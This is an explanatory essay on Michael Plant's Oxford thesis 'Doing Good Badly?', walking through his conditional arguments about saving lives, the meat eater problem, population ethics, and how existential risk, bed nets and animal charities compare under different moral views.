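# Michael Plant's DPhil thesis "Doing Good Badly?" and its arguments about effective altruism's priorities

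## The thesis and the question it asks

Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good, and then act on the answer. Moral philosophers have long asked whether people ought to do as much good as they can, but by 2019 academics had seriously studied how to do it for only about ten years. *Doing Good Badly?* (Plant, 2019) examines the movement's answers about which problems to work on and which charities to fund. Michael Plant completed it as a doctoral thesis in philosophy at St Cross College, Oxford, in August 2019.

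Hilary Greaves and Peter Singer were the main supervisors, and William MacAskill and Frank Arntzenius stood in during Greaves's two periods of maternity leave. Singer and MacAskill are also the writers Plant criticises most. Each published a founding book of effective altruism in 2015. Singer's was *The Most Good You Can Do*, and MacAskill's was *Doing Good Better*, whose title Plant's reverses. Plant points to a tension between Singer's case for rescuing strangers and his case against eating meat. He asks why both men rely on income and health statistics when they seem to care about happiness, and he devotes a chapter to the method of ranking problems that MacAskill describes. The second chapter extends Greaves's earlier work on population size.

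Plant takes effective altruists to have three top priorities, in no fixed order. They are to help the world's poorest people, either with life-saving medical treatment or by relieving poverty itself; to prevent global catastrophes, such as a nuclear war or one caused by a rogue artificial intelligence; and to end factory farming. Effective altruists prioritize problems that do well on scale (how many people a problem affects and how badly), solvability (what share of it extra resources would solve), and neglectedness (how little money and effort already go to it). Plant doubts that anyone can apply these criteria without first judging particular solutions.

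All three are still priorities, but their order has changed. Rethink Priorities (2025), in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, reviewed a decade of surveys of the movement. Global health and poverty dominated the early surveys. Only AI risks and animal welfare have risen steadily in the ratings since the surveys first asked about them.

### Conditional arguments

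The thesis has seven chapters, most of which stand alone. Chapters 1 to 3 are about saving lives, by which Plant means preventing premature deaths. Chapters 4, 6 and 7 are about improving lives, by which he means making people happier while they are alive. Chapter 5 examines how effective altruists rank the world's problems, which they call cause prioritisation, and chapter 6 proposes another method and applies it to happiness. Only chapter 1 deals with what morality requires of people, while the rest are about which outcomes are better.

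Plant defends no single moral view and works towards no single conclusion. He leaves the question of which moral theory is true to other philosophers, who have already put a great deal of effort into it. His arguments have the form "if this moral view is true, this surprising result follows". In the opening chapter, he supposes that eating meat is wrong because of the suffering it causes to animals, and then asks what this implies about rescuing people who eat meat. A reader who sees nothing wrong with eating meat can accept every step of the argument without changing what they do. Throughout the thesis, Plant does assume that people ought to do the most good with some of their spare resources, and that it is worth finding out how. He expects few people to dispute either assumption.

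Arguments of this kind suit a field in which hardly anyone agrees on the starting points. A reader who accepts the reasoning but finds the conclusion unacceptable may treat it as evidence against the moral view the argument started from. The argument therefore shows that certain beliefs conflict, but it cannot settle alone which to reject. Even where Plant recommends giving one up, as he does in the first chapter, his advice is for people who keep the moral view he began with.

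Plant expects the thesis to interest mainly those who, like him, think the practical priority is to make people happy, rather than to make happy people or to prevent the making of unhappy animals. He adapts the phrase from the philosopher Jan Narveson, who wrote in 1973 that morality favours making people happy and is neutral about making happy people. Plant's career fits this priority. He founded the Happier Lives Institute in 2019 to study how charities affect happiness, according to its profile, *Dr Michael Plant*. He also does not argue that people who already prioritise something other than saving or improving lives should reconsider.

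The lack of such an argument matters most for existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Some people put this risk first because a vast number of people might live in the future. Plant shows that their case depends on whether bringing those people into existence makes the world better, which philosophers dispute. He does not claim that those who put existential risk first are mistaken.

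### Saving a child and having a child

Two acts illustrate the disagreement. In the first, a donation saves a two-and-a-half-year-old girl from dying of malaria, and she lives for another sixty years. In the second, a couple conceive a boy who would not otherwise have existed, and he lives to the same age. Suppose both are equally happy in every year of their lives, and ignore any children they may have. Which act does more good?

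Answering this requires a population axiology, which ranks outcomes by value when the number and identity of the people in them can differ. The girl's case alone does not require one, because she has already been born and the same people will have existed whether she lives or dies. As Greaves explains in *Population axiology*, a survey of the subject, total and average well-being give the same ranking in such cases. They can give different rankings in the boy's case, because his birth changes the number of people who ever live. If his life is good, it raises the total, but it raises the average only if it is better than the average life.

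Totalism is the view that an outcome's value is the sum of the lifetime well-being of everyone who ever lives. Greaves writes this as the number of people multiplied by their average well-being:

V(X) = |X| × (average well-being in X)

If each happy year counts as one unit, saving the girl adds 60 units and having the boy adds 62.5. On Totalism, then, creating a child does slightly more good than saving one, ignoring effects on other people. Plant treats the two as equal in his calculations for simplicity. The comparison assumes that what a person loses by dying is the well-being she would otherwise have had, which some philosophers reject. It also needs a zero point, the level at which a life becomes worth living. An extra year or person below that level reduces the total.

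Many people deny that the boy's birth makes the world better. If it did, there would be some moral reason to have children simply because they would be happy, and these people think there is none. On a person-affecting view, creating happy people does not in itself make an outcome better. In the strict version that Plant uses, only present people count, or only those who will exist whatever we do. The girl counts on either criterion, but the boy does not, because when the couple are deciding, he does not yet exist and whether he ever will depends on their choice. Saving her therefore still adds 60 units, while having him adds none, however happy he would be. Most people drawn to such views still think it would be bad to create a child whose life was not worth living. This exception becomes important in the case of factory-farmed chickens.

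Each view has an awkward consequence. Totalism implies that for any world, however good, there is a better one in which every life is barely worth living, provided enough people live in it. Philosophers call this the Repugnant Conclusion. Strict neutrality about creating people has a different problem, which the philosopher John Broome has pressed. If having the boy with a wonderful life is exactly as good for the world as not having him, and so is having him with a mediocre life, then the two lives should be equally good outcomes. But the wonderful life is better for him and worse for nobody.

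There is also little hope of finding a view without such problems. Greaves describes a series of proofs, each showing that no population axiology can meet every requirement in some set, though each requirement looks compelling on its own. She concludes that choosing an axiology appears to be a matter of choosing which intuition one is least unwilling to give up. This seems to me the best defence of Plant's method, since a donor who cannot wait for philosophers to agree can at least learn what she should fund on each view.

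Everything so far has concerned self-regarding value, the value of a life to the person who lives it. Other-regarding value is the value of a person's life or death to everyone else, including animals. If the girl dies, her parents will grieve. If she lives, she will work and contribute to the economy, use land and water, and perhaps eat many chickens. The boy would do these things too, but if his parents never conceive him, nobody will grieve for him. Other-regarding value can therefore be positive or negative, and it differs between the two children even when their own lives are equally good. Totalists count these effects on everybody, while on a strict person-affecting view they count only when they fall on people who themselves count.

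Plant suspects that people who think saving lives is the best use of money are considering little besides the benefit to the person saved, such as the sixty years of life a girl would gain.

### GiveWell and the Against Malaria Foundation

Plant takes his cost estimates from GiveWell, a charity evaluator that looks for programmes that save or improve lives the most per dollar. Singer and MacAskill base their recommendations on GiveWell's work, so they and Plant, their student, rely on the same estimates. For years GiveWell's top choice was the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bed nets that protect people, especially children under five, from the mosquitoes that carry malaria.

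The thesis puts the cost of saving a life at about $4,500. Nobody can identify the child who would have died, but across a large enough number of nets, there is about one fewer death for every $4,500 spent. If a saved child lives another sixty years, as Plant supposes, each year of life costs $75. The estimate has since risen to $5,500 per life for the grants GiveWell directed to the foundation in 2022 to 2024, according to its *Our Top Charities* page, last updated in September 2025. A net costs about $6, so that is roughly 900 nets for each death averted.

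Comparing the foundation with a charity that makes poor people richer also requires an exchange rate between lives and money. At the time of the thesis, GiveWell got one by asking its staff how many years of doubled consumption for one person were morally equivalent to saving a child under five, then combining their answers. One such year came out at 2% of the value of saving the child, so fifty of them equalled one life. Plant calls the combined figure a black box and nobody's view in particular. Better data could correct the $4,500 estimate, but the 2% is a moral judgement. A donor could accept all of GiveWell's data and still rank the charities differently because they hold a different view of how much a small child loses by dying or how money affects happiness.

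A lot of money depends on the ranking. GiveWell estimates that donors gave roughly $100 million to its top recommendations in 2017, $57 million of it to charities that save lives. The eight charities on its list when Plant was writing included several that mainly improve lives, through cash transfers or treatment for intestinal worms. All four on the 2025 list prevent the deaths of children. GiveWell directed around $427 million in 2025, about $124 million of it to those four. In August 2026 the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (2026) announced its largest grant ever, $276 million including GiveWell's share, for the Against Malaria Foundation to supply some 90 million nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. GiveWell expects the nets to prevent roughly 67,000 deaths, or one for every $4,100.

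### Plant's conclusions

Plant reaches three main conclusions. First, the case for saving lives is weaker than it looks, because saving lives might do no good overall, and even if it does some, spending the money in other ways may do at least as much. Second, self-reports can measure happiness, and based on that evidence, treating mental illness is an overlooked way to improve lives that may be even more cost-effective than relieving poverty. Third, the method effective altruists use to rank the world's problems needs a moderate rethink, after which it is less illuminating than they might have hoped.

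Plant does not conclude that effective altruists have been doing good badly. He keeps the question mark in the title partly because, he says, it is unclear how anyone would evaluate the charge. To establish the charge, he would also have needed to say which moral view is right, a question he set aside at the start.

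## Whether saving a life does good once its effects on others are counted

In his first two chapters, Plant examines how good or bad saving a life is for others. The first chapter covers the animals that the saved person will eat, and the second covers the other people who share the planet.

### Rescuing people who eat meat

Singer has argued since 1972 that anyone who passes a child drowning in a shallow pond must wade in, even at the cost of ruined clothes. Since 1975 he has also argued that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong because of the suffering it causes. Many people agree with him on both points, but Plant thinks the two beliefs probably conflict. He shows this with three claims:

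- **Easy rescue:** we must save a stranger's life when we can do it on the spot at trivial cost.
- **No greater evil:** we need not prevent something bad if doing so brings about something even worse.
- **Harm to animals:** an average stranger's diet causes so much animal suffering that saving him is, in expectation, worse than letting him die.

If the claim about animals is true, rescuing a stranger makes the outcome worse. "No greater evil" then implies that we need not do it, but easy rescue implies that we must, so at least one of the three claims must be false. To support "no greater evil", Plant imagines finding a dictator in the pond who will torture thousands if he lives. Hardly anyone thinks we must pull him out, so most of the dispute is over the claim about animals.

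For simplicity, Plant assumes that meat eaters eat only chicken. An American who got the recommended 20 kg of protein a year from chicken meat would eat about 83 birds, each living around seven weeks. That is 10 to 11 years of chicken life for each year of human life, which Plant rounds down to 10. He also assumes that these chickens have bad lives, since his argument is for people who already object to meat because of the suffering. On these assumptions, and other effects aside, saving a meat eater does more harm than good unless people are over ten times as happy as chickens are unhappy.

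Plant thinks the ratio could plausibly be about one. He says that most of his waking hours feel only mildly good and that he does not experience chronic pleasure, whereas factory-farmed chickens live in crowded sheds and, according to one veterinary scientist, spend the last fifth of their lives in chronic pain. If so, a meat eater causes ten times as much unhappiness as the happiness they experience.

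Farm statistics can establish the number of chickens, but the ratio comes from one philosopher's introspection and some footage of farms. Plant replies that anyone who condemns meat eating for the suffering it causes has already compared human and animal welfare. That is true, but they need only a rough judgement to conclude that a miserable life outweighs the pleasure of a few meals. Saying how many such lives outweigh a human life requires a much more precise one. Plant adds that even if human and animal welfare are incomparable, saving and not saving the stranger are plausibly both permissible, so easy rescue would still be false.

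### Discounting the harm

Critics can accept the number of chickens and still argue that the harm weighs less than Plant supposes. They might argue that human lives contain friendship and knowledge as well as happiness, but at a ratio of one, these goods would have to contribute nine times as much to an average life as its happiness does. They might also argue that animal welfare matters less than human welfare, but the discount would have to be 90%. Shelly Kagan, a philosopher who thinks some discount may be justified, expects it to be small. A discount based on rationality would also apply to the pain of infants and of people with severe cognitive disabilities.

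Cultured meat, which laboratories grow from animal cells, might end the suffering. Suppose the stranger is Tim, who is 30 and has 40 years left. If his diet causes ten chicken-years of suffering a year, four years of eating cancel out the happiness of the rest of his life, so saving him does good overall only if cultured meat replaces farmed meat within four years. Even sympathisers have doubts about the technology. *Cultivating doubt*, a 2025 post on the EA Forum, effective altruism's online discussion board, questions whether promoting it should remain a priority.

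Plant concedes that several modest discounts together can defeat the argument. In his example, people are three times as happy as chickens are unhappy, animal welfare counts for half, and cultured meat replaces farmed meat in 20 years. If a year of one chicken's unhappiness is one unit, Tim's 40 years are worth 120 units to him. His diet creates 200 chicken-years, which count as 100 units, so saving him is slightly better than not saving him, even without counting friendship or knowledge. None of these assumptions is extreme, and Plant's warning against choosing discounts to get a comfortable answer is no reason to think they are wrong.

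Singer has fewer ways to defend the claim that saving a life does good overall, because he rejects giving animals' welfare less weight on account of their species and holds that only happiness matters in itself. If cultured meat is 20 years away, he would have to believe that people are at least five times as happy as chickens are unhappy.

Some philosophers deny that small harms always add up, and think that no number of headaches could outweigh a death. To test whether a harm is large enough to count, Alex Voorhoeve asks whether you would be permitted to spare yourself that harm instead of saving a stranger's life. At a ratio of one, a chicken's life is as bad as losing seven weeks of human happiness, and at a ratio of five, about ten days. Plant pictures the loss as time in a coma. He thinks you would clearly be permitted to let a stranger die to avoid seven weeks in a coma, and that ten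 days is a borderline case. Anyone who thinks you should accept even seven weeks in a coma to save the stranger will conclude that the chickens' suffering cannot outweigh a human life. Plant admits that he has no decisive argument here.

If the claim about animals holds, Plant would give up the duty of easy rescue. He thinks the duty seems obvious only because we assume that saving a life is very good overall. We would still have to rescue people we were confident did not eat meat. Consequentialists such as Singer, who think we must bring about the better outcome, would have to go further and say that saving the child in the pond is wrong.

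This conclusion applies mainly to rich countries. About 95% of Americans eat meat and 99% of the country's animal products come from factory farms, but people in poor countries eat much less meat. For charities that work in poor countries, harm to animals only somewhat reduces the value of saving lives. It also reduces the value of relieving poverty, because people eat more meat as they get richer.

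The argument also assumes that creating an unhappy animal makes the world worse, which is the premise Plant is most inclined to doubt. On a strict person-affecting view, chickens that do not yet exist, and may never exist, do not count, so the problem does not arise. It still arises for the many people who hold such a view but make an exception for miserable lives.

### The 2022 version and its critics

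Plant (2022) revised the argument in *The Meat Eater Problem*, published in the *Journal of Controversial Ideas*. He still assumes that meat eaters eat only chicken, but instead of working from how much protein a person needs, he divides the 1.44 billion years that American farm chickens live through annually by the country's population, which gives about five chicken-years per person. This halves the estimate and makes the argument easier to resist. A species discount of 80% is now enough, as is the arrival of cultured meat within eight years. With the three modest discounts from the thesis, Tim's 120 units are now weighed against only 50. Plant also makes a weaker claim, that reasonable people will disagree about whether rescuing a stranger does more harm than good, and he finds even that disturbing.

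The new version also answers the objection that one shopper makes no difference. Suppose shops order chickens in batches of 50. Each purchase then has a one-in-fifty chance of triggering an order for 50 more, so on average it adds one chicken.

Rescuing the stranger and then dealing with his diet does not fully solve the problem. If asking him to give up meat has a 10% chance of working, it removes only 10% of the expected harm. Donating to an animal charity would help different animals from the ones he eats, and if donating does so much good, a consequentialist should donate and still not rescue him. Plant denies that any of this would justify killing meat eaters. Many people think doing harm is worse than allowing it, and someone imprisoned for murder can do little good.

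The EA Forum's topic page, *Meat eater problem*, lists two standard replies. One is that farm animals may have good lives, but Plant's intended readers already deny this. The other is that helping people has little effect on how much meat they eat. The page cites one estimate that an extra $1,000 a year for a fairly poor person causes between 1 and 190 days of animal suffering, a range so wide that it can hardly settle the question.

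In the thread *How do you deal with the meat eater problem*, a commenter argues that the problem is tiny compared with the choice of where to give, because the biggest loss to animals by far when someone donates to a global health charity is that an animal charity did not get the money. This is a good reason for donors not to dwell on the problem, but it does not apply to saving a drowning child, because the rescuer is not choosing between charities.

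A later post, *GiveWell may have made 1 billion dollars of harmful grants*, applied the argument to GiveWell's funding. Some readers blamed its author's utilitarianism, but one commenter pointed out that people with very different moral views could reach the same conclusion. Plant's version supports the commenter, because many non-utilitarians also accept its premise that we need not bring about the greater evil.

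### Saving lives and preventing births

Many people believe that the Earth is overpopulated and that family planning is good partly because it leads to fewer births. Most of them also think saving lives is good. Plant calls this combination of beliefs the Intuitive View. The beliefs are in tension because letting people die would also reduce the population. Greaves (2014) notes in *The social disvalue of premature deaths* that even campaigners for lower birth rates do not call for less public safety.

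To explain how both beliefs could be true, she distinguishes two kinds of effect on others. Some depend only on whether a person is there, such as what he produces, the resources he uses and the animals he eats. The world loses these effects equally if he dies or if his parents never conceive him. Plant calls their total the absence value. Other effects, such as grief or the loss of a family's breadwinner, arise only when someone who already exists dies. Preventing them is the transition value of saving a life. Write S for the self-regarding value of a life, A for its absence value and T for its transition value. Then:

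Saving a life = S + A + T

Averting a life = −(S + A)

Plant measures all of these in well-being-adjusted life-years, or WALYs. One WALY is a year of life at an average level of well-being. Tim's remaining 40 years are worth 40 WALYs to him. Plant puts the transition value at 2, which he considers an upper limit, based on how far people's life satisfaction falls after a bereavement. The absence value of Tim's 40 years is unknown, so call it X. A new person would live for 70 years, or 1.75 times as long, and on Totalism:

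Saving Tim = 42 + X

Averting a life = −1.75(40 + X)

On a strict person-affecting view, the happiness an unconceived person would have had does not count, so averting a life is worth −1.75X, while saving Tim is still worth 42 + X. Plant defines the optimum population as the size at which adding an average new life makes the world neither better nor worse. The table shows the values at that point and at the point where saving Tim stops being good.

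| View | Population | X | Saving Tim | Averting a life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Totalism | Optimum | −40 | 2 | 0 |
| Totalism | Saving stops being good | −42 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Strict person-affecting view | Optimum | 0 | 42 | 0 |
| Strict person-affecting view | Saving stops being good | −42 | 0 | 73.5 |

(The thesis's prose swaps the two values in the top row, but its formulas give the ones shown here.)

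On each view, saving lives and averting lives are both good only if X lies between that view's two values. On Totalism that range is 2 WALYs wide, and Plant thinks it would be a striking coincidence if X fell inside it. On the person-affecting view the range is 42 WALYs wide, so the Intuitive View could easily be true. Greaves suspects that people overlook the conflict because they find it natural to think that creating a happy person has no value in itself.

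### The problem for Singer

Singer recommends both charities that save lives and charities that provide family planning. He has also told Plant that, with reservations, he thinks Totalism is correct. These positions are consistent only if X is in the narrow range, in which case neither kind of charity does much good by saving or averting lives. For example, if a bed net saves a child from malaria and she lives another 60 years, saving her is worth 62 WALYs when we ignore absence value. At the optimum population, her absence value is −60, which reduces the total to 2 WALYs. Saving her would therefore remain the best option only if it looked over 30 times as good as the alternatives when we ignored absence value.

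It also doesn't help to say that the world is overpopulated only in the everyday sense that extra people make life worse for others. If X is −20, Tim's existence is a burden on others, but saving him is still worth 22 WALYs. Averting a life, however, does 35 WALYs of harm, because that life would have been worth more than its burden on others.

Plant considers several replies, including that a person's effect on others varies with age. Greaves points out that a 15-year-old has used up years of food and schooling that she has not yet made up for through work. Saving someone about to start work could therefore do a lot of good, even if a whole new life would add nothing overall. Plant finds this plausible but says nobody knows how large the effect is. The argument would also imply that it is good if people die just after they retire. And it barely strengthens the case for bed nets, because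 a child under five has most of her upbringing still to come.

Another reply is that saving children leads to fewer births, because parents who expect their children to survive choose to have fewer. Plant cites a GiveWell estimate of about one fewer birth for each life saved. On Totalism, one fewer birth cancels the saved life except for the transition value, so the total is again 2 WALYs. Even four fewer births per life saved would bring the total to at most 8, if the Intuitive View is true and all the lives are equally long. The reply works much better on a person-affecting view, because one fewer birth then cancels only the saved person's effects on others, and all 42 WALYs remain.

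Singer has a better reply, which Plant does not list. Family planning mostly prevents births that parents do not want, and these may be much worse for the parents than an average birth. Suppose X is −35 for Tim but −45 for an unwanted child, measured over the same 40 years. Saving Tim is then worth 7 WALYs and averting the birth 8.75. This would let a Totalist support both kinds of charity without relying on a coincidence, though it would not make the Intuitive View true of lives in general.

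### Is the world overpopulated?

Plant thinks nobody knows whether saving a life does good once its effects on others are counted. An obvious starting point is the Earth's carrying capacity, the largest population it can support indefinitely. Of 65 estimates that Joel Cohen collected in 1995, half lie between 5 and 14 billion people and a third are above 20 billion. In *Can Earth support 4 billion people sustainably and well?*, Cohen (2024) mentions another estimate he left out, of at least 10 million billion. According to *How many people can the Earth support?*, the estimates have become more scattered over time, which would be odd if they measured a constant of nature. One reason for the scatter is that the limit depends on technology, and larger populations may invent more of it.

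Carrying capacity would not settle the question anyway, because it measures how many people can live, not how well they live. Plant describes an economic model that would cover both, but in 2019 he knew of nobody who had tried to estimate the figures it needs. Eden and Kuruc (2023) have since estimated a central part. On the figures they use, a population 10% larger raises productivity by 2 to 6% in the long run, because more people produce more ideas. Sharing natural resources among more people lowers incomes by only about 0.2 to 1%. They conclude that, at the world's current population size, adding people raises long-run incomes.

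If Eden and Kuruc are right, and if higher incomes make people better off, X could well be positive for a Totalist who considers only humans. The world would then be underpopulated. Ord (2014), in *Overpopulation or Underpopulation?*, had already argued that population ethics often ignores the benefits of having more people. But many of the gains Eden and Kuruc describe would go to people who do not yet exist. On a strict person-affecting view, these gains hardly count, and what matters is whether an extra child burdens people alive now.

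Absence value also includes effects on animals, which could outweigh everything else. On the 2022 estimate, if chickens are as unhappy as people are happy, an American's next 40 years of meat eating would contribute −200 WALYs to X. Saving him would then be bad and averting lives like his would be very good, both on Totalism and on any person-affecting view that counts miserable animals. Plant warns against settling the question this way just because the animals are easier to count. The effects on other people might be even larger, and nobody is sure whether they are good or bad.

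## How moral views and cost estimates rank existential risk against other causes

In his third chapter, Plant sets aside nearly all effects on other people and asks whether saving children would then do the most good. The answer depends on a population axiology and on an account of how bad death is for the person who dies. He considers three such accounts:

- **Deprivationism:** death is as bad for you as the well-being you would otherwise have had was good. All else equal, a two-year-old loses more than a 20-year-old.
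- **The time-relative interest account:** your loss also depends on how strong your psychological connection is to your future self. A small child's connection is weak, so the 20-year-old loses more.
- **Epicureanism:** a longer life is no better for you than a shorter one. Dying can still hurt, and other people can still grieve.

Plant pairs Totalism with deprivationism, and person-affecting views with each of the three accounts. He thinks the vast majority of people hold one of these four combinations or something like it. He argues that saving children is not obviously the best option under any of them.

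### Extinction and the people who might come after

For a Totalist who accepts deprivationism, the main rival to bed nets is reducing existential risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated in 2003 that our local supercluster of galaxies could support 10²³ people, so even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction would be worth an enormous amount. Plant assumes a much smaller future, in which humanity lasts another 100,000 years with 7 billion people in each century, or 7 trillion lives in total. He supposes that the risk of extinction is 1% this century and zero afterwards, and that a project such as tracking and deflecting asteroids would cut this century's risk to 0.99% for $1 billion a year.

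Plant concludes that $10,000 spent this way would create 700 lives in expectation, but an arithmetic error makes this figure ten times too high. Cutting the risk by 0.01 percentage points is worth 700 million lives and takes a hundred years of spending at $1 billion a year. One year's spending therefore creates 7 million lives, not the 70 million stated in the thesis, and $10,000 creates 70. The Against Malaria Foundation would save about two lives with the same $10,000, so preventing extinction is about 35 times better, not over 300 times as Plant's figure implies.

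The correction doesn't change the ranking, but the ranking depends on the assumption that the danger ends with this century. If the risk stayed at 1% in every later century, humanity could expect to last about 100 more centuries instead of 1,000, and $10,000 would save only seven lives. The number would be roughly the same if the constant risk were higher, because a 1% cut would then remove more risk but protect a shorter future. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to the philosopher David Thorstad, suggests a 5 or 10% probability that some development, such as space settlement, will secure our long-term survival. In Plant's example, a 10% chance of lasting safety would raise the number of lives saved from seven to about 13.

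The amount by which the project reduces the risk is also an assumption. If $1 billion a year bought a thirty-fifth of that reduction, bed nets would do just as well. Plant adds that a Totalist could resist the conclusion by arguing that future lives will not be good on average, that we cannot affect the far future, or that expected value is a poor guide when the probabilities are tiny and the stakes are vast.

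### Extinction and the people alive now

On a strict person-affecting view, the 7 trillion future people do not count, but extinction would still kill everyone alive, which a deprivationist considers a huge loss. In *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, Lewis (2018) estimated the cost of reducing that loss. The world had 7.6 billion people, with an average age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5, so immediate extinction would take an average of 32.5 years from each person, or 247 billion years in total. Lewis assumed the risk and the $1 billion project that Plant later borrowed for his Totalist example, and arrived at $9,200 per year of life saved, with a range from $1,500 to $26,000.

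Bed nets cost about $75 per year of life, so they appear more than 120 times as cost-effective as preventing extinction. Plant considers this enough to show that saving children is the better option on this view.

Lewis's figure of $9,200 per year of life is higher than his main inputs imply. A 1% cut in an annual risk of one in 10,000 lowers the risk by one in a million, which saves 247,000 expected years of life for $1 billion, or about $4,000 each. In Lewis's simulation, the expected gain is around 330,000 years, or $3,000 each. He reports a higher figure because he averages the cost per year across simulated cases, and the cases in which the money achieves little raise that average. A donor who wants to save the most years in expectation should use the $3,000 figure, which makes bed nets about 40 times better instead of 120.

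To close that gap, the risk or the effect of spending on it would have to be much larger than Lewis assumed. He considers his inputs conservative and thinks people who disagree with them could reasonably put extinction risk first even on a person-affecting view. In the comments on *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, one reader pointed out that work to prevent extinction also prevents smaller, much more likely catastrophes, and guessed that this might increase the benefit tenfold. Another mentioned Bostrom's suggestion that people alive today might live extremely long lives if humanity survives.

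Delay, by contrast, reduces the value of preventing a catastrophe if only present people count. Preventing an asteroid strike due in 30 years helps only those who will be over 30 by then, and preventing one due in 1,000 years helps nobody. Plant calls this contingent time discounting because the value falls with delay, even though nobody treats later years as less important in themselves.

Lewis concludes that reducing extinction risk is a good buy on a person-affecting view, though probably not the best. It compares well with health spending in rich countries, such as the £20,000 to £30,000 that Britain's National Health Service will pay for a year of healthy life. People who are unsure about population ethics therefore do not have to treat the work as worthless if Totalism is false. In *Extinction risk and population ethics*, Greaves (2016) considered Totalism, person-affecting views and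 the view that average well-being is what matters, and likewise concluded that we should take extinction seriously.

### Farmed animals and pets

Helping farmed animals competes more strongly with helping children on a person-affecting view that makes an exception for miserable lives. Plant uses an Animal Charity Evaluators estimate that a dollar given to The Humane League spares 0.56 years of farmed animal life. The group campaigns for people and organisations to adopt practices that reduce the animals' suffering. At that rate, the $75 that buys a year of human life would spare 42 animal years. Plant gives a figure of about 150 because he treats an animal year as costing $0.50, but the estimate implies $1.79.

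On the corrected figure, bed nets do more good only if people are over 42 times as happy as farmed animals are unhappy. Plant's first chapter suggested that the ratio might be about one, in which case the animal campaigns would still do much more good. But the estimate is very uncertain. The evaluators' 90% interval runs from 6.9 years spared per dollar to 0.84 years added, so they could not rule out the campaigns making things worse.

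If the view makes no exception for miserable lives, the chicken campaigns lose nearly all their value, because chickens live so briefly that a successful campaign changes which chickens will exist and does almost nothing for those alive today. Cats and dogs in shelters, however, already exist. Plant cites an estimate that $1,000 saves seven of them, and supposes that each would live another eight years. The $4,500 that saves a child for 60 years would therefore buy 252 years for pets, so a donor could prefer the shelter even if a pet's year were worth only a quarter of a person's. But the comparison may be purely hypothetical, because the shelters Plant looked up all said they did not put animals down. Leaving shelters aside, saving children looks strong on this view, unless improving people's lives does more good.

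### If death is less bad for children

The time-relative interest account makes saving small children less valuable, but does not specify how much less. In the version Plant uses, saving a life is most valuable when the person is in their twenties or thirties. A 20-year-old's claim might be 10% stronger than a two-year-old's, or ten times stronger. Plant thinks no one can compare charities until this is settled. He also agrees with Greaves that the account probably describes how we feel about deaths at different ages, not how bad those deaths are.

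Sparing farmed animals looks relatively better on this account because it prevents suffering, and the account discounts only lost future life. Animal shelters look worse because many people think a cat or dog has little psychological connection to its future.

For an Epicurean, saving a child does the child no good, so the main benefit is sparing her family grief. Plant values this at up to four WELLBYs. One WELLBY is a one-point gain in one person's life satisfaction, on a 0 to 10 scale, for one year. If saving a child costs $4,500, that is up to about 0.9 WELLBYs per $1,000 (the thesis says 1.1), compared with his estimate of 7.4 for a charity that treats depression. Extinction would matter to an Epicurean mainly because of the suffering it caused, so a painless extinction would hardly matter.

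### Person-affecting views that count the far future

Plant's calculations about extinction use the strict person-affecting view. Many people who hold person-affecting views instead accept the procreative asymmetry, which makes an exception for miserable lives. The far future can matter a great deal to them because it may contain a vast number of miserable people.

The implications for extinction depend on whether happy lives can make up for miserable ones. Suppose there will be 99 happy people for every miserable one. If nothing can make up for the miserable life, a longer future only adds to the harm, and extinction would be better as far as future people are concerned. The philosopher Nils Holtug made this argument in 2004. On a neutralising form of the asymmetry, happy lives can cancel out the misery but cannot make the future better than an empty one, so survival is neutral if there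 is enough happiness and bad if there is not. Both forms give people strong reason to prevent future misery, but no reason to prevent extinction for the sake of the happy people who would follow.

Mogensen, in *Do not go gentle*, disputes Holtug's argument that the asymmetry favours extinction. Nobody knows how much misery a longer future would contain, so a complete theory must also include a way to weigh the probabilities. Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, reviews the many difficulties this raises and proposes principles for resolving them.

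On other person-affecting views, the well-being of whoever will exist matters, regardless of which individuals they are. The difference is important because almost anything we do affects who meets whom and when they conceive, and so who is born. Thornley, in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, illustrates this with a choice between creating Healthy, whose well-being would be 100, and Unhealthy, whose well-being would be 1. Either choice is permissible if we treat them as two separate people, neither of whom need exist, but we must create Healthy if we treat them as two ways of filling one place in the population. The second approach gives us reason to leave future generations a stable climate and good institutions, but no reason to ensure that they exist. In a footnote, Plant distinguishes this kind of view from the strict one he uses.

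The same example raises one of the main objections to the strict view, since few people believe it makes no difference whether we create Healthy or Unhealthy. On the strict view, it would also be fine to bury a bomb that will explode in 1,000 years, because everyone it kills will owe their existence to choices made after today, and it would be wrong to make even a small sacrifice to prevent the birth of a huge number of people with awful lives. Making exceptions for these cases leads back to the views that count the far future.

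Thornley raises a more general objection, using imaginary cases in which one person divides into two. Person-affecting views appeal to many people because they do not require sacrifices just to create more happy people. But someone who divides may reasonably claim that both resulting lives matter to her now. A view that accepts this claim can require large sacrifices so that more people come out of a division, much as Totalism can require them so that more people are born. If the view rejects the claim, it no longer seems to be about what is good for people. Thornley concludes that we should prefer views without person-affecting restrictions, though he acknowledges that these have drawbacks too. Totalism could require everyone alive to accept a life barely worth living for less than a one-in-a-million chance of securing a long and happy future.

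### Can we rank problems before looking at solutions?

Moral views explain only part of the difference between these results. The rest comes from estimates of what money can achieve, which effective altruists often organise by scale, solvability and neglectedness. In chapter 5, Plant examines MacAskill's more exact version of the method, in which the three factors multiply to give cost-effectiveness:

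Scale × solvability × neglectedness = good done per extra dollar

In the extinction estimate, for example, suppose other people already plan to spend $100 billion on the problem over the century, and the $1 billion project would double this.

| Factor | Meaning | Extinction example |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Good done by solving 1% of the problem | 700 million lives |
| Solvability | Share of the problem solved by 1% more resources | 0.01% |
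| Neglectedness | Increase in resources from an extra $1 billion | 1% |

Multiplying these gives 7 million lives per $1 billion, or 70 per $10,000, as before. If others plan to spend ten times as much, an extra $1 billion increases resources by only 0.1%, but a 1% increase is then ten times as much money and solves ten times as much of the problem. The answer stays the same because the project still achieves the same amount.

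In reality, the project would probably achieve less if others were spending more, because people tend to take the best opportunities first. This is why neglectedness matters. But to know how much less good each further dollar does, we need to know what opportunities remain. Every number in the example depends on the assumption that a particular project would cut the risk by 1%. Plant concludes that we cannot say which of two serious problems deserves more money without judging, at least roughly, the best solutions to each.

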